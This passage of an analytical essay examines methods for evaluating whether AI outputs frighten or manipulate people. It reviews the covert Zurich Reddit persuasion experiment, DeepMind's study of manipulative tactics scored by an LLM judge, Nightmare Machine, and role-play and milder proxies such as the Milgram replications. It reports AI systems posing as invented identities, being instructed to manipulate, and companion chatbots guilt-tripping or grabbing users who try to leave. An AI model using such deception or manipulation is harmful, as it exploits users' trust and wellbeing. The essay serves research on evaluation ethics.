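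Some accounts also used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had checked every comment for harm, so they evidently did not consider it harmful to pose as a rape victim.

Personalised AI replies earned deltas 18% of the time and generic ones 17%. Replies from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments earned them 9% of the time, compared with 3% for human commenters. The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the team randomised posts among the three kinds of AI reply, not between AI and human replies. Posters also award deltas publicly, and some may do so out of politeness.

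The team discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. That may be acceptable in a study of persuasion, but a study of fear should count deleting a post, like quitting the study, as a possible sign of distress.

### The ethics committee's advice and the aftermath

Unlike Facebook, the Zurich researchers had submitted their plan to a university ethics committee. According to 404 Media, the committee found the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The forum banned AI-written comments, so obeying the rules would have meant dropping or redesigning the experiment. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead. Their write-up said the committee had approved the study.

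The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. They said they had complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project had yielded important insights and posed minimal risks. After a public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

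It was still unclear who was responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that, according to the university, the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university does not seem to have since published the findings of its internal inquiry, and there is no sign that Reddit has sued.

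In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argued that researchers may skip consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. For the Reddit study, she would also have required the moderators' permission. She thought the fake trauma therapist probably made the study too risky to qualify, but admitted that she might not have foreseen it.

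Her admission points to a difficulty with reviewing any AI experiment. A committee can't read a model's replies in advance, as it could a questionnaire. For a fear study, the committee would have to set limits on what the AI may say and have someone independent check each message against them, since the Zurich team's checks of its own messages were not enough.

The deception may also have harmed people who never received an AI reply. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. A hidden fear study could do similar damage if it led users to dismiss a real threat as another experiment.

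### Did the researchers have to hide the test?

The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that paid volunteers who know they are being watched may behave unnaturally. But studies with recruited participants can reveal a good deal about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

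The worry about realism is still justified. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned some of 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. An evaluator who saw only the second result would have greatly overestimated how much a chatbot changes minds in ordinary use.

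Kalla's participants used a custom-built chatbot and presumably knew they had joined some kind of study, so researchers can achieve a fair amount of realism without experimenting on strangers. The result does not show whether realism would increase or reduce fear. Someone might dismiss a threat that interrupts their homework, or find it far more frightening because there is no experimenter in the next room.

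### What a hidden test of fear would involve

One advantage of a hidden test is that people would be more likely to believe the threat. The Zurich team reported that no user said they suspected its comments came from an AI.

The same secrecy prevents researchers from screening people. They can't interview someone about panic attacks or a violent former partner without revealing that a study is under way. A model that infers a person's age from old posts could perhaps infer an anxiety disorder too, but this would profile people's health without their permission and miss everyone who doesn't write about such things online.

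People can't withdraw from a study they don't know about. The researchers see only text, so if a user stops replying, they can't tell whether the person is bored or having a panic attack. They may have no name or phone number to follow up with. If the user has deleted the account, the researchers can't explain that the threat was false.

Crude measures also require researchers to frighten more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.02, similar to the largest Facebook found, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group. For an effect size of 0.5, which a good laboratory measure might detect, they need 64 per group. Suppose a threatening message gave 1 person in 1,000 a panic attack. The larger study would then cause about 39 panic attacks in people who had not agreed to take part.

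## Do ratings of an AI's output predict how it affects people?

Ratings can probably distinguish plainly disturbing output from neutral output, but there is little evidence that they can predict which of two disturbing outputs will frighten people more. When researchers have looked at both an AI's output and people's responses to it, the two often haven't matched. None of the studies below caused severe fear, so nobody knows how well ratings would predict it.

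Ratings are appealing because hardly anyone has to be frightened to produce them. An evaluator collects a model's messages, images or voice recordings and has them scored for how frightening they are. The scorers can be members of the public who vote, experts who apply a rubric (a written list of criteria), or an LLM judge (a language model that applies such a rubric to another model's output). The evaluator then uses the score to predict how the output would affect its audience.

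A score for how scary an AI's output seems doesn't measure how much fear it causes. Most adults can tell that a horror-film poster is meant to be scary without being scared by it.

### A million votes on frightening faces

*Nightmare Machine* (Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to use AI to frighten people. The researchers trained an image generator on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities and used it to produce new faces. A second program then redrew each face in the style of a single chosen picture.

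The researchers put 500 of these altered faces on a public website, where visitors saw a random selection and voted on whether each face was scary. Over nine months, more than 300,000 people from 147 countries cast 1,091,345 votes. Slightly more than half of the votes were for "scary".

The researchers recognised that the votes might not measure fear, because someone who clicks "scary" may only mean that a face looks the way scary faces are supposed to look. So they ran an experiment with 752 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group saw the ten faces with the most "scary" votes, another saw the ten with the fewest, and a third saw ten ordinary photographs of people with neutral expressions. Participants answered short versions of the STAI and PANAS questionnaires.

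Both sets of altered faces made people more anxious than the ordinary photographs did. The effect size was 0.58 for the most-voted faces and 0.48 for the least-voted. Negative feelings also rose, by 0.66 and 0.59. The two altered sets did not differ significantly on either measure.

This makes the votes a poor proxy for the anxiety a face causes. If a company had used them as a safety filter and published only the faces voted least scary, those faces would still have raised anxiety about four-fifths as much as the ones voted scariest.

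The votes may still contain some information. The most-voted faces had slightly larger effects on every measure, and only they significantly reduced positive feelings. With about 250 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between the two altered sets, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Collecting more votes would not have helped much, because the faces already averaged about 2,200 each, enough to estimate a face's share of "scary" votes to within about two percentage points.

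The images were also too similar to test the votes fairly. Every altered face came from the same generator and the same style picture, so the set included nothing as mild as a cheerful cartoon or as disturbing as a photograph of a massacre. Ratings that predict anxiety well across a wide range of images can appear to predict it poorly within a narrow one. If ratings of scariness correlated at 0.6 with anxiety across all kinds of image, the standard formula for a restricted range would give a correlation of about 0.24 in a set where the ratings had a third of their usual spread. The experiment is therefore evidence that votes rank similar images poorly, but it provides little evidence about how they would rank very different ones.

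Even the clear difference between altered and ordinary faces is hard to interpret. The altered faces were distorted and artificial, while the ordinary ones were photographs of real people, so participants may have disliked the distortion without being afraid. The questionnaires could not separate fear from dislike. The six-item STAI covers feeling calm, tense, upset, relaxed, content and worried, but omits the full version's item about feeling frightened. The short PANAS, like the full one, mixes fear with other bad feelings, and the researchers reported only the total.

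The average vote was also a poor guide to individual tastes. Yanardag and colleagues tried to predict people's votes from those of users with similar preferences, counting "scary" as +1 and "not scary" as −1. Their typical error was 0.93. Guessing zero every time would have given an error of 1, so the model removed only about 14% of the squared error. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a person might vote differently on the same face the next day.

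The researchers also trained a neural network to distinguish the 200 faces with the most "scary" votes from the 200 with the most "not scary" votes. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network was in effect an early automated judge, but it predicted the votes only modestly well, and the votes only weakly predicted anxiety.

The paper reports that an institutional review board approved the collection of votes and IP addresses. It mentions no approval for the Mechanical Turk experiment and describes no consent procedure, screening or debriefing. The researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them, and the faces were probably milder than many horror films. Still, anyone planning a more frightening version would need to take all of these steps.

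### Asking about the image or about the viewer

Depending on its wording, a rating can measure how scary people judge a face to be ("Is this face scary?") or how afraid they feel when they look at it ("How afraid are you?").

In *Beyond traditional stimuli*, Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026) asked both kinds of question about AI-generated images. Half the images in their first study were neutral, such as a man sleeping under a tree, and half were negative, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. The 74 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, completed the sentence "This image is…" on a scale from very negative to very positive, then "My reaction to this image is…" on a scale from weakly to highly aroused.

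Across two studies, people tended to report more arousal from images they rated as more negative, with moderate to strong correlations. This is more encouraging than the Nightmare Machine's result, perhaps because the images varied much more. But the same people gave both answers, one right after the other, and someone who has just called a picture very negative may feel obliged to report a strong reaction. An evaluator needs one group's ratings to predict another group's feelings, which is harder. Arousal ratings also don't distinguish fear from disgust or excitement.

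Chiu and colleagues worried that participants in their first study had become used to the images, having already seen them in another task. For the second study, they recruited people who had not seen the images. Professional raters could also become used to the material they rate. An expert who has read 500 death threats this month may find the next one fairly mild, although its recipient would not.

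Few studies directly measure how much fear AI-written text causes. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) did so in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* They had ChatGPT 3.5 write 500-word messages about lesser-known harms of smoking, including blindness and hip fractures, in either a sombre or a humorous tone. Each of 480 American smokers read one of these messages or an essay about how tobacco grows. The smokers then rated how fearful, afraid and scared they had felt while reading, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal).

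Readers' emotional responses largely matched what earlier research on health campaigns would predict, so the tone the researchers asked for was a fair guide to what people felt. But the fear was weak, with an average rating of 2.1 across all 480 people. The health messages also made readers think the featured illnesses were more likely, but did not significantly strengthen their intention to quit. An evaluator who measured only intentions could have concluded that the messages had no effect.

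People can easily guess that an essay about going blind would frighten smokers more than a botany lesson would. But an evaluator more often has to compare two versions of a chatbot that both sometimes make threats, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could rank messages that similar.

### How accurate is an LLM judge?

In the DeepMind manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and to guilt. They checked the judge's accuracy in several ways and got very different results.

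The first check used clear examples, labelled by two to five outside professors for each tactic. The judge was right about 95% of the time. The second check used harder cases. For each tactic, two people labelled each of up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge was right about 57% of the time on these replies, and when it flagged a tactic, the human labels agreed in about 70% of cases.

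The judge's accuracy in ordinary conversations is probably in between, because the first set left out borderline replies and the second left out obviously innocent ones. An error rate like this may be tolerable for comparing two models if the judge makes similar mistakes about both. It would be a bigger problem if one model wrote blunt threats and the other wrote subtle ones, since the judge would miss more of the subtle ones.

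The researchers then had experts label a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, and their agreement with the ordinary human labellers was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels reflect a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople's do. This seems generous, given how low 0.15 is. A simpler explanation is that neither people nor the judge could apply the definitions consistently to borderline replies.

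The definition of an appeal to fear may be part of the problem. It covers stimulating "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. The judge has only a transcript, so it has to infer whether the danger is exaggerated and whether the emotion would be excessive. A rubric for threats could avoid some of this inference by using criteria that can be checked in the text, such as whether the chatbot names the user's address or claims that someone is on the way.

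Even a judge that always agreed with experts would measure only what a reply contains, and the evaluator would still have to show that the contents predict fear. Errors at the two steps compound. In an invented example, the judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with experts' scores, which correlate at 0.5 with how afraid people feel. If the judge picks up nothing about fear that the experts miss, its scores will correlate with fear at only 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5) and account for about 12% of the variance in fear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should account for at least 25%.

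### Did more manipulation have more effect?

The DeepMind experiments also tested the second step, but for persuasion rather than fear. Participants first gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the AI for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

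The experiments involved a good deal of deception. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health experiments that they were testing new AI platforms. The investment funds, food supplements and non-profits were all fictitious, and participants were barred from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the non-profits.

In the policy experiments, the AI used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when the researchers instructed it to, but this had little extra effect on people. About 49% of those who initially disagreed with the instructed version switched to its side, compared with 46% for the version without those instructions and 31% for the cards. The share who gave up some of their bonus was almost the same for the two versions, at 14.7% and 14.6%.

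The instruction to manipulate made more difference in health and finance than in policy. In the health experiments, 55% of people who initially preferred the other supplement switched when the AI was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% without that instruction and 46% with the cards. In finance, the instruction also helped the AI strengthen people's existing preferences. The researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they did not count tactics in health or finance. It is therefore unclear whether the extra effect came from the tactics or from some other change in how the AI argued.

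Participants' ratings of the AI's helpfulness did little to reveal manipulation. In the policy experiments, they rated it 4.24 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate them and 4.25 when it did not. In the health experiments, they rated the version with those instructions as more helpful (3.16 versus 2.71), so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have preferred it.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics. Appeals to guilt, like appeals to fear, were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. A total count of tactics would hide these differences.

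However, these correlations are fragile. Eight tactics and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two would reach the usual threshold of significance by chance even if no tactic had any effect. The researchers did not correct for this, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

Even if the result for fear is real, it could mean either that the appeals failed to frighten people or that they frightened people and made them distrust the AI. These explanations have opposite implications for an evaluation of fear, and a measure of belief cannot distinguish between them.

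*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary of the work, calls it the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world", but also notes that results from a controlled laboratory setting do not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The caveat deserves more weight than the claim, because the researchers have shown that their method can detect changes in opinion during an experiment but haven't compared those changes with how the same AI affects people who use it at home.

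Effects also depended on the audience. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Votes on the Nightmare Machine's images also varied by country. Yanardag and colleagues report that voters in Greece and Switzerland found one face especially scary, while voters in China and Taiwan mostly did not. A single score for each output therefore can't predict its effect everywhere. An evaluator would need raters who resemble the likely audience, or evidence that the differences between audiences are small.

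### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, allow a milder test that is closer to emotion. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first collected 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave when a user said goodbye. Two raters sorted the replies into categories, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. Five of the apps used such tactics, which appeared in 37% of those apps' replies.

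The raters agreed almost perfectly, with scores between 0.91 and 1 for each app. So people can apply a rubric consistently, at least when the researchers who designed it do the rating and the text is a single short reply. Their agreement does not show that the categories predict how users will react.

The researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the real apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

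| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed (seconds) | Readers' intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 70 |

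The reply that hinted at one more thing kept people in the chat longest, but it did not make readers significantly more likely to say they would leave the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. Readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but apparently did not mind it much. An evaluator who ranked the replies by how strongly readers objected would have put the most effective one last.

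This comparison is an imperfect test of ratings because nobody asked the readers to predict how long other people would stay. They could have been right both about what was objectionable and about what was effective, since these are different things. But an evaluator who uses objections as a proxy for influence assumes that the two go together, which was not the case here.

The emotion a reply seemed to target was also a poor guide to why people stayed. A reply such as "I exist solely for you" looks like an appeal to guilt. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants about guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment, and found no sign that guilt explained the extra messages people sent. Anger did explain them for all five manipulative replies, and curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Some people may have felt guilty without staying because of it, but a rater who labelled the reply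 "guilt" would have missed the anger that seems to have mattered more.

The reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm comes closest to a threat. In a sample of participants who wrote back to it, about a third reacted negatively, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. The researchers did not ask about fear, although a few extra questions would have been enough. How long people stayed doesn't show whether they were afraid. In the sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seem to have stayed out of politeness.

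The experiment was low-risk and had been approved by an ethics board, but one participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left, and of another who had hit him. This is only one comment, but it suggests that a chatbot's text can remind people of experiences that no rater would know about.

### The same words in a different situation

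Radiologists have long worried that the jargon in scan reports frightens patients, which implies that a plainer report should be less alarming. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 803 people on Mechanical Turk either an original brain-scan report or a version that ChatGPT had simplified.

The simplified report raised the average comprehension quiz score only slightly, from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7. Anxiety was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.23 and 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5. A readability score would therefore not have helped predict anxiety in this experiment.

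People who understood the report better were also slightly more anxious, with a correlation of 0.18. Alarifi and colleagues call this a "paradox of clarity" and suggest that understanding a report can make it more worrying. The experiment supports that idea only weakly, because the AI's version improved understanding so little that anxiety would hardly have changed even if better understanding does increase anxiety. The correlation could also reflect differences between people, such as how carefully they read.

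Many participants seem not to have read carefully. About nine in ten had a university degree, yet 73% scored in the inadequate or marginal range on a test of reading basic health information. They were paid 25 cents each. Their average anxiety was close to the middle of the scale, roughly where random answers would put it. Careless answers would hide a real difference between the reports, so the result is poor evidence that simplification has no effect on anxiety.

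The experiment was exempt from full ethics review because it posed little risk. Participants consented, learned of the possible risks and could stop at any time. But it was safe largely because the scan belonged to a stranger. Unlike the participants, a patient who reads the same sentence about a lesion in their own brain has reason to fear for themselves.

What people believe about an output can also change its effect. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* tested a call to action on American adults, either alone or with an AI-generated picture of catastrophic flooding. Realistic pictures reduced support when viewers suspected that they were artificial. The study measured support rather than fear, but the same problem would arise with a frightening voice recording. Raters who know that an AI made the recording may find it unconvincing, but it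 may terrify a parent who believes the voice is their child's.

An evaluator could give raters more context, for instance by telling them to imagine that the voice is their daughter's. But the raters would then be predicting how they would feel as well as scoring the recording, and people may be bad at such predictions.

Researchers could check ratings against real reactions in more serious situations, but this raises the ethical problem that ratings were supposed to avoid. King says that DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically when more is at stake, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to study audio and video. Those experiments could help show whether a judge's scores predict distress in conversations that matter to people. Researchers may never find an acceptable experiment to check the scores for a convincing kidnapping call.

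## Can forecasts, role-play or milder exposure stand in for acute fear?

Forecasts, role-play and milder exposure all use real people without terrifying them. An evaluator can use these methods to learn a fair amount about mild fear, but nobody knows how to convert their results into an estimate of acute fear. The best-known success is a replication of Milgram's study that stopped early, and it worked only because Milgram had already run the full version.

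### How well do experts forecast an experiment?

Forecasting requires the fewest resources. The evaluator describes a frightening test to experts or ordinary people and asks them what would happen, without running it.

Milgram asked 40 psychiatrists to forecast the results of his obedience study. They expected most participants to stop by 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, and about 1 in 1,000 to reach 450 volts, but 65% did. Milgram also asked people to predict their own behavior, and according to Macmillan, most were sure they would stop soon after the learner first showed pain.

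This is only one experiment, and it is famous partly because its result was surprising, so it probably exaggerates how often experts are wrong. The forecasters may also have known too little about the situation. *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience* (Geller, 1975) describes how the psychologist Don Mixon read people partial descriptions of the study and asked how it would end. As Mixon changed the description, predicted rates of full obedience ranged from 0% to 90%.

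Some of Mixon's descriptions must therefore have led people to roughly the right answer, but he could tell which ones only because he knew Milgram's results. An evaluator who asked people to forecast reactions to a new chatbot would not know which description to trust.

### How well do people predict their own fear?

Psychologists often find that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them, and this seems to be true of people with anxiety disorders. In a typical study, patients predict how afraid they will be in, for example, a crowded shop, then go in and rate how afraid they were. Hilleke, Lang and Helbig-Lang (2021), in *Match or Mismatch?*, reviewed 50 articles on expected and experienced fear. In most of the studies, people had expected more fear than they felt.

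People can also underestimate how afraid they would be, perhaps especially when a situation doesn't sound frightening. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. 27% said they would feel angry and only 2% afraid. About two-thirds said they would refuse to answer at least one question.

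The researchers then advertised a research job and interviewed 50 women who did not know they were in a study. Some were asked the same three harassing questions, while others were asked questions that were just as surprising but not sexual, such as whether people found them morbid. The women asked the harassing questions reported being afraid, and none of them refused to answer.

The comparison is inexact because the women who imagined the interview described their feelings in writing, while those who went through it rated a list of moods, which may have drawn out fear they would not have mentioned unprompted. A commenter on Mind Hacks' *Why women don't report sexual harassment* (2017) thought "fear" was an odd word for something closer to social discomfort. The result is still a warning for an evaluator who shows people a transcript of a threatening chatbot, because readers can easily imagine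 answering back.

Woodzicka and LaFrance had to harass unsuspecting job applicants to discover this mistake. Checking forecasts of acute fear the same way would mean terrifying people.

People both overestimate and underestimate how afraid they will be, so there is no standard correction for their forecasts. If volunteers predict that a threatening call would frighten them 40 points out of 100, the true figure could be 25 or 70. An evaluator could try to measure each volunteer's bias with milder experiences. Simply Psychology's *Overestimating Fear Doesn’t Predict Exposure Therapy Success for Panic Disorder* describes a German trial in which 268 patients predicted their fear on a scale from 0 to 10 before each exposure to something they feared, then rated it afterwards. A similar procedure would show which volunteers are good at predicting their reaction to an eerie message, but those volunteers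 could still badly misjudge their reaction to a kidnapping call.

### Acting instead of being deceived

In the 1960s and 1970s, some psychologists proposed role-play as an honest alternative to deception. Herbert Kelman, an influential supporter, thought participants might cooperate with researchers instead of being fooled. Researchers would tell people what was fake and ask them to behave as if it were real. In a test of a kidnapping hoax, a parent would know the call was staged but try to respond as they would to a real one.

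The psychologist Jonathan Freedman objected that role-play measures what people believe they would do, not what they would actually do. In 1969 he wrote that most role-play would take psychology back to a time before science, "when intuition and consensus took the place of data".

Mixon distinguished between imagining a situation and acting it out. Geller argued that Freedman's objection applied only to imagining. When Freedman raised the objection, he knew of no study in which people had acted out a whole experiment with props.

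Later studies in which people role-played Milgram's experiment got results close to his. In one of Mixon's experiments, six of ten men went to 450 volts, even though he used a paper shock machine and read the other parts aloud himself. In a 1970 study by other researchers, 70% of students went that far. While pretending the shocks were real, these students rated the last ones about as painful as Milgram's deceived participants had, but their ratings fell to nearly zero when they stopped pretending. A role player could likewise report fear without feeling it.

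### Geller's role-played Milgram study

Geller ran a more elaborate test with Milgram's original equipment. A "project director" who did no acting during the session told each man that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The men then went through one of three versions of the experiment. Two judges later watched videotapes and rated how involved each man had been in his role.

| Version | Milgram's participants who went to 450 volts | All of Geller's role players | Geller's most involved role players |
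|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 (65%) | 16 of 31 (52%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Experimenter out of the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Learner took part on condition that he could stop | 16 of 40 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

None of the differences between Milgram's participants and the role players was statistically significant, but the groups were small. With the experimenter in the room, the figures are compatible with anything from role-play lowering obedience by 36 percentage points to raising it by 10. Sending the experimenter out of the room reduced obedience by 42.5 points in Milgram's study and by 18 in Geller's, so role-play may have reproduced less than half of that effect.

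Geller predicted that men who became absorbed in the role would respond to the experimenter's absence as Milgram's participants had. The most involved men matched Milgram's figures almost exactly in two versions. But each group had only nine or ten men, so one man deciding differently would have changed the result by at least 10 percentage points. An evaluator also couldn't easily recruit good role players in advance, because Geller's questionnaire on role-playing ability did not predict the judges' ratings.

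The role-play deceived, or at least confused, some of the men. During the session, about 19% either believed the shocks were real or weren't sure, and some of the realistic behaviour may have come from them.

Nearly half of the men who went to 450 volts said they would not have behaved at all the same way if they had believed the shocks were real. This seems to support Freedman, but their answers are forecasts, and Milgram's study had already shown that people are bad at predicting whether they would keep giving shocks they believed were real.

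### Is acted fear real fear?

Fear is probably harder to act out than obedience, which may only require pressing a switch. Geller's review of earlier research includes two studies of anxiety, and both count against using role-play as a substitute. In 1967 Martin Greenberg asked students at their desks to pretend that they were about to take part in an experiment with a shock machine. He tried to make some of them more anxious than others, but the role players did not respond to the difference. In 1974 David Holmes and David Bennett found that role players could imitate the anxiety ratings of deceived participants but not their bodily reactions, which a questionnaire alone would have missed.

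Greenberg's method was closer to imagining than to acting, and more convincing role-play can upset people. Among the men who went to 450 volts in Geller's role-play study, the most involved averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (extremely tense) to 7 (extremely calm), while the least involved averaged 4.5. One man cried afterwards. Geller wrote that he would never again put participants under so much stress, even though only one of more than a hundred people had refused to take part.

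More realistic role-play is therefore less safe, as the psychologist V. Lee Hamilton had warned a year earlier. Role-play still treats people better than a hoax does, because they know they are in an experiment and can stop.

Professional actors might give more realistic performances. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) had 14 actors develop characters with a director, then placed them in five versions of Milgram's experiment without telling them everything about the situation. That is only about three actors per version. Actors are also an unusual sample for estimating how a chatbot would affect other people, because they are practiced at summoning emotions.

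### Stopping at 150 volts

Jerry Burger's 2009 replication of Milgram's experiment deceived participants, as the original had, rather than asking them to pretend, but it stopped before the worst part. According to Elms (2009), review boards had discouraged or prevented such research, and Burger's was the first close replication published in the United States in several decades.

Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* reports that 79% of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts went on to 450 volts. Burger therefore ended each session as soon as a participant either refused to continue after 150 volts or began the next question. He also had clinical psychologists screen the volunteers and told participants almost immediately that the learner had received no shocks.

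In Burger's main condition, 70% of people were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. If 79% of those ready to continue had gone to the end, as in Milgram's version, that would have been about 55% of Burger's participants (0.70 × 0.79). Without Milgram's data, the share going to the end could have been anything from 0% to 70%. Someone who had run only the short version in 1960 could have agreed with the psychiatrists that almost everyone would stop soon afterwards.

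The psychologist Arthur Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, calls this method the "150-volt solution" and thinks it could reopen research on the behavioural aspects of obedience. It is much less useful for studying emotion, because Milgram recorded where each man stopped but not the man's distress at each voltage, so nobody can use his data to calculate how upset Burger's participants would have been at 450 volts.

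Other researchers have made the shocks milder throughout. Behavioral Scientist describes a 2015 replication by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues in which the shocks were weaker but obedience was higher than in Milgram's study, perhaps because participants had less to object to. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, dropped the cover story and had volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders. This experiment is more honest, but its participants have no reason to think they are killing someone.

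Someone evaluating an AI's capacity to frighten people has no equivalent of Milgram's full results. The army's experiments on terrified soldiers don't provide one, because the researchers didn't first measure how the same men reacted to a milder version of the threat.

### A victim everyone knew was unreal

Researchers can also soften an experiment by staging the frightening events in virtual reality and telling people that they aren't real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) asked 34 people to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a word test wrong. All of them knew that she didn't exist. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her protest as the shocks grew stronger. The other 11 saw her briefly at the start, then received only her answers, as text.

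Six of the 23 who could see her stopped before the last of the 20 shocks, while all 11 in the text group finished. If the two versions had been equally upsetting, all six would have been in the group that could see her by chance about 1 time in 13, so this difference is only suggestive. But 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of the 11.

Participants also reacted physically. Average heart rate in the group that could see her rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 near the end of the test. In the text group it was 78 at rest and 79 near the end. Skin conductance around the time of the shocks was also higher in the group that could see her than in the text group.

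Perhaps the most striking result came when the woman stopped answering. Participants had been told to treat silence as a mistake and give a shock. Those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling the answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues also looked for signs of concern for the victim in a later virtual version with 40 participants, reported in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018).

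The 2006 experiment can't show whether the woman's appearance or her protests caused the stress, because the text group got neither. Slater and colleagues also left out a participant who quit after only five shocks and may have been one of the most upset.

Still, the results are good evidence that people can react to something they know is unreal. People can also fear for themselves in such situations. Students on a virtual plank reported more fear and had faster heart rates even though they could not fall. A volunteer who knows that a chatbot's threats are part of a test may therefore feel some fear.

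No one knows how much weaker that fear would be than the real thing. Slater and colleagues thought their participants reacted like Milgram's but less intensely, partly because the virtual woman protested less violently. Knowing that the danger is fake may also reduce fear more with written threats than with virtual heights. A virtual drop still looks like a drop to someone who knows it isn't real, but "I know where you live" is frightening mainly if it might be true.

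Making the simulation more convincing would reduce this problem but bring back the ethical one. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of such experiments, quotes a critic who thought the virtual Milgram study was "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature". Slater and colleagues accept that the objections to Milgram's experiment would apply again if people could no longer tell virtual reality from the real world.

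### Two curves that agree until it matters

An evaluator could test several mild threats of increasing strength and use the trend to estimate how much fear a severe one would cause. Suppose the strength of a threat, or its dose, runs from 1 (a vaguely unsettling remark) to 6 (a kidnapping call that the listener believes). The evaluator tests doses 1 and 2, which raise fear by 5 and 10 points on a 100-point scale.

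The simplest guess is that each dose adds another 5 points:

steady curve: fear = 5 × dose

But a steeper curve fits the same two results equally well:

steep curve: fear = 5 × dose + (5/12) × dose × (dose − 1) × (dose − 2)

The extra term is zero at doses 1 and 2, so the curves differ only at higher doses:

| Dose | Steady curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 |
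| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 30 | 80 |

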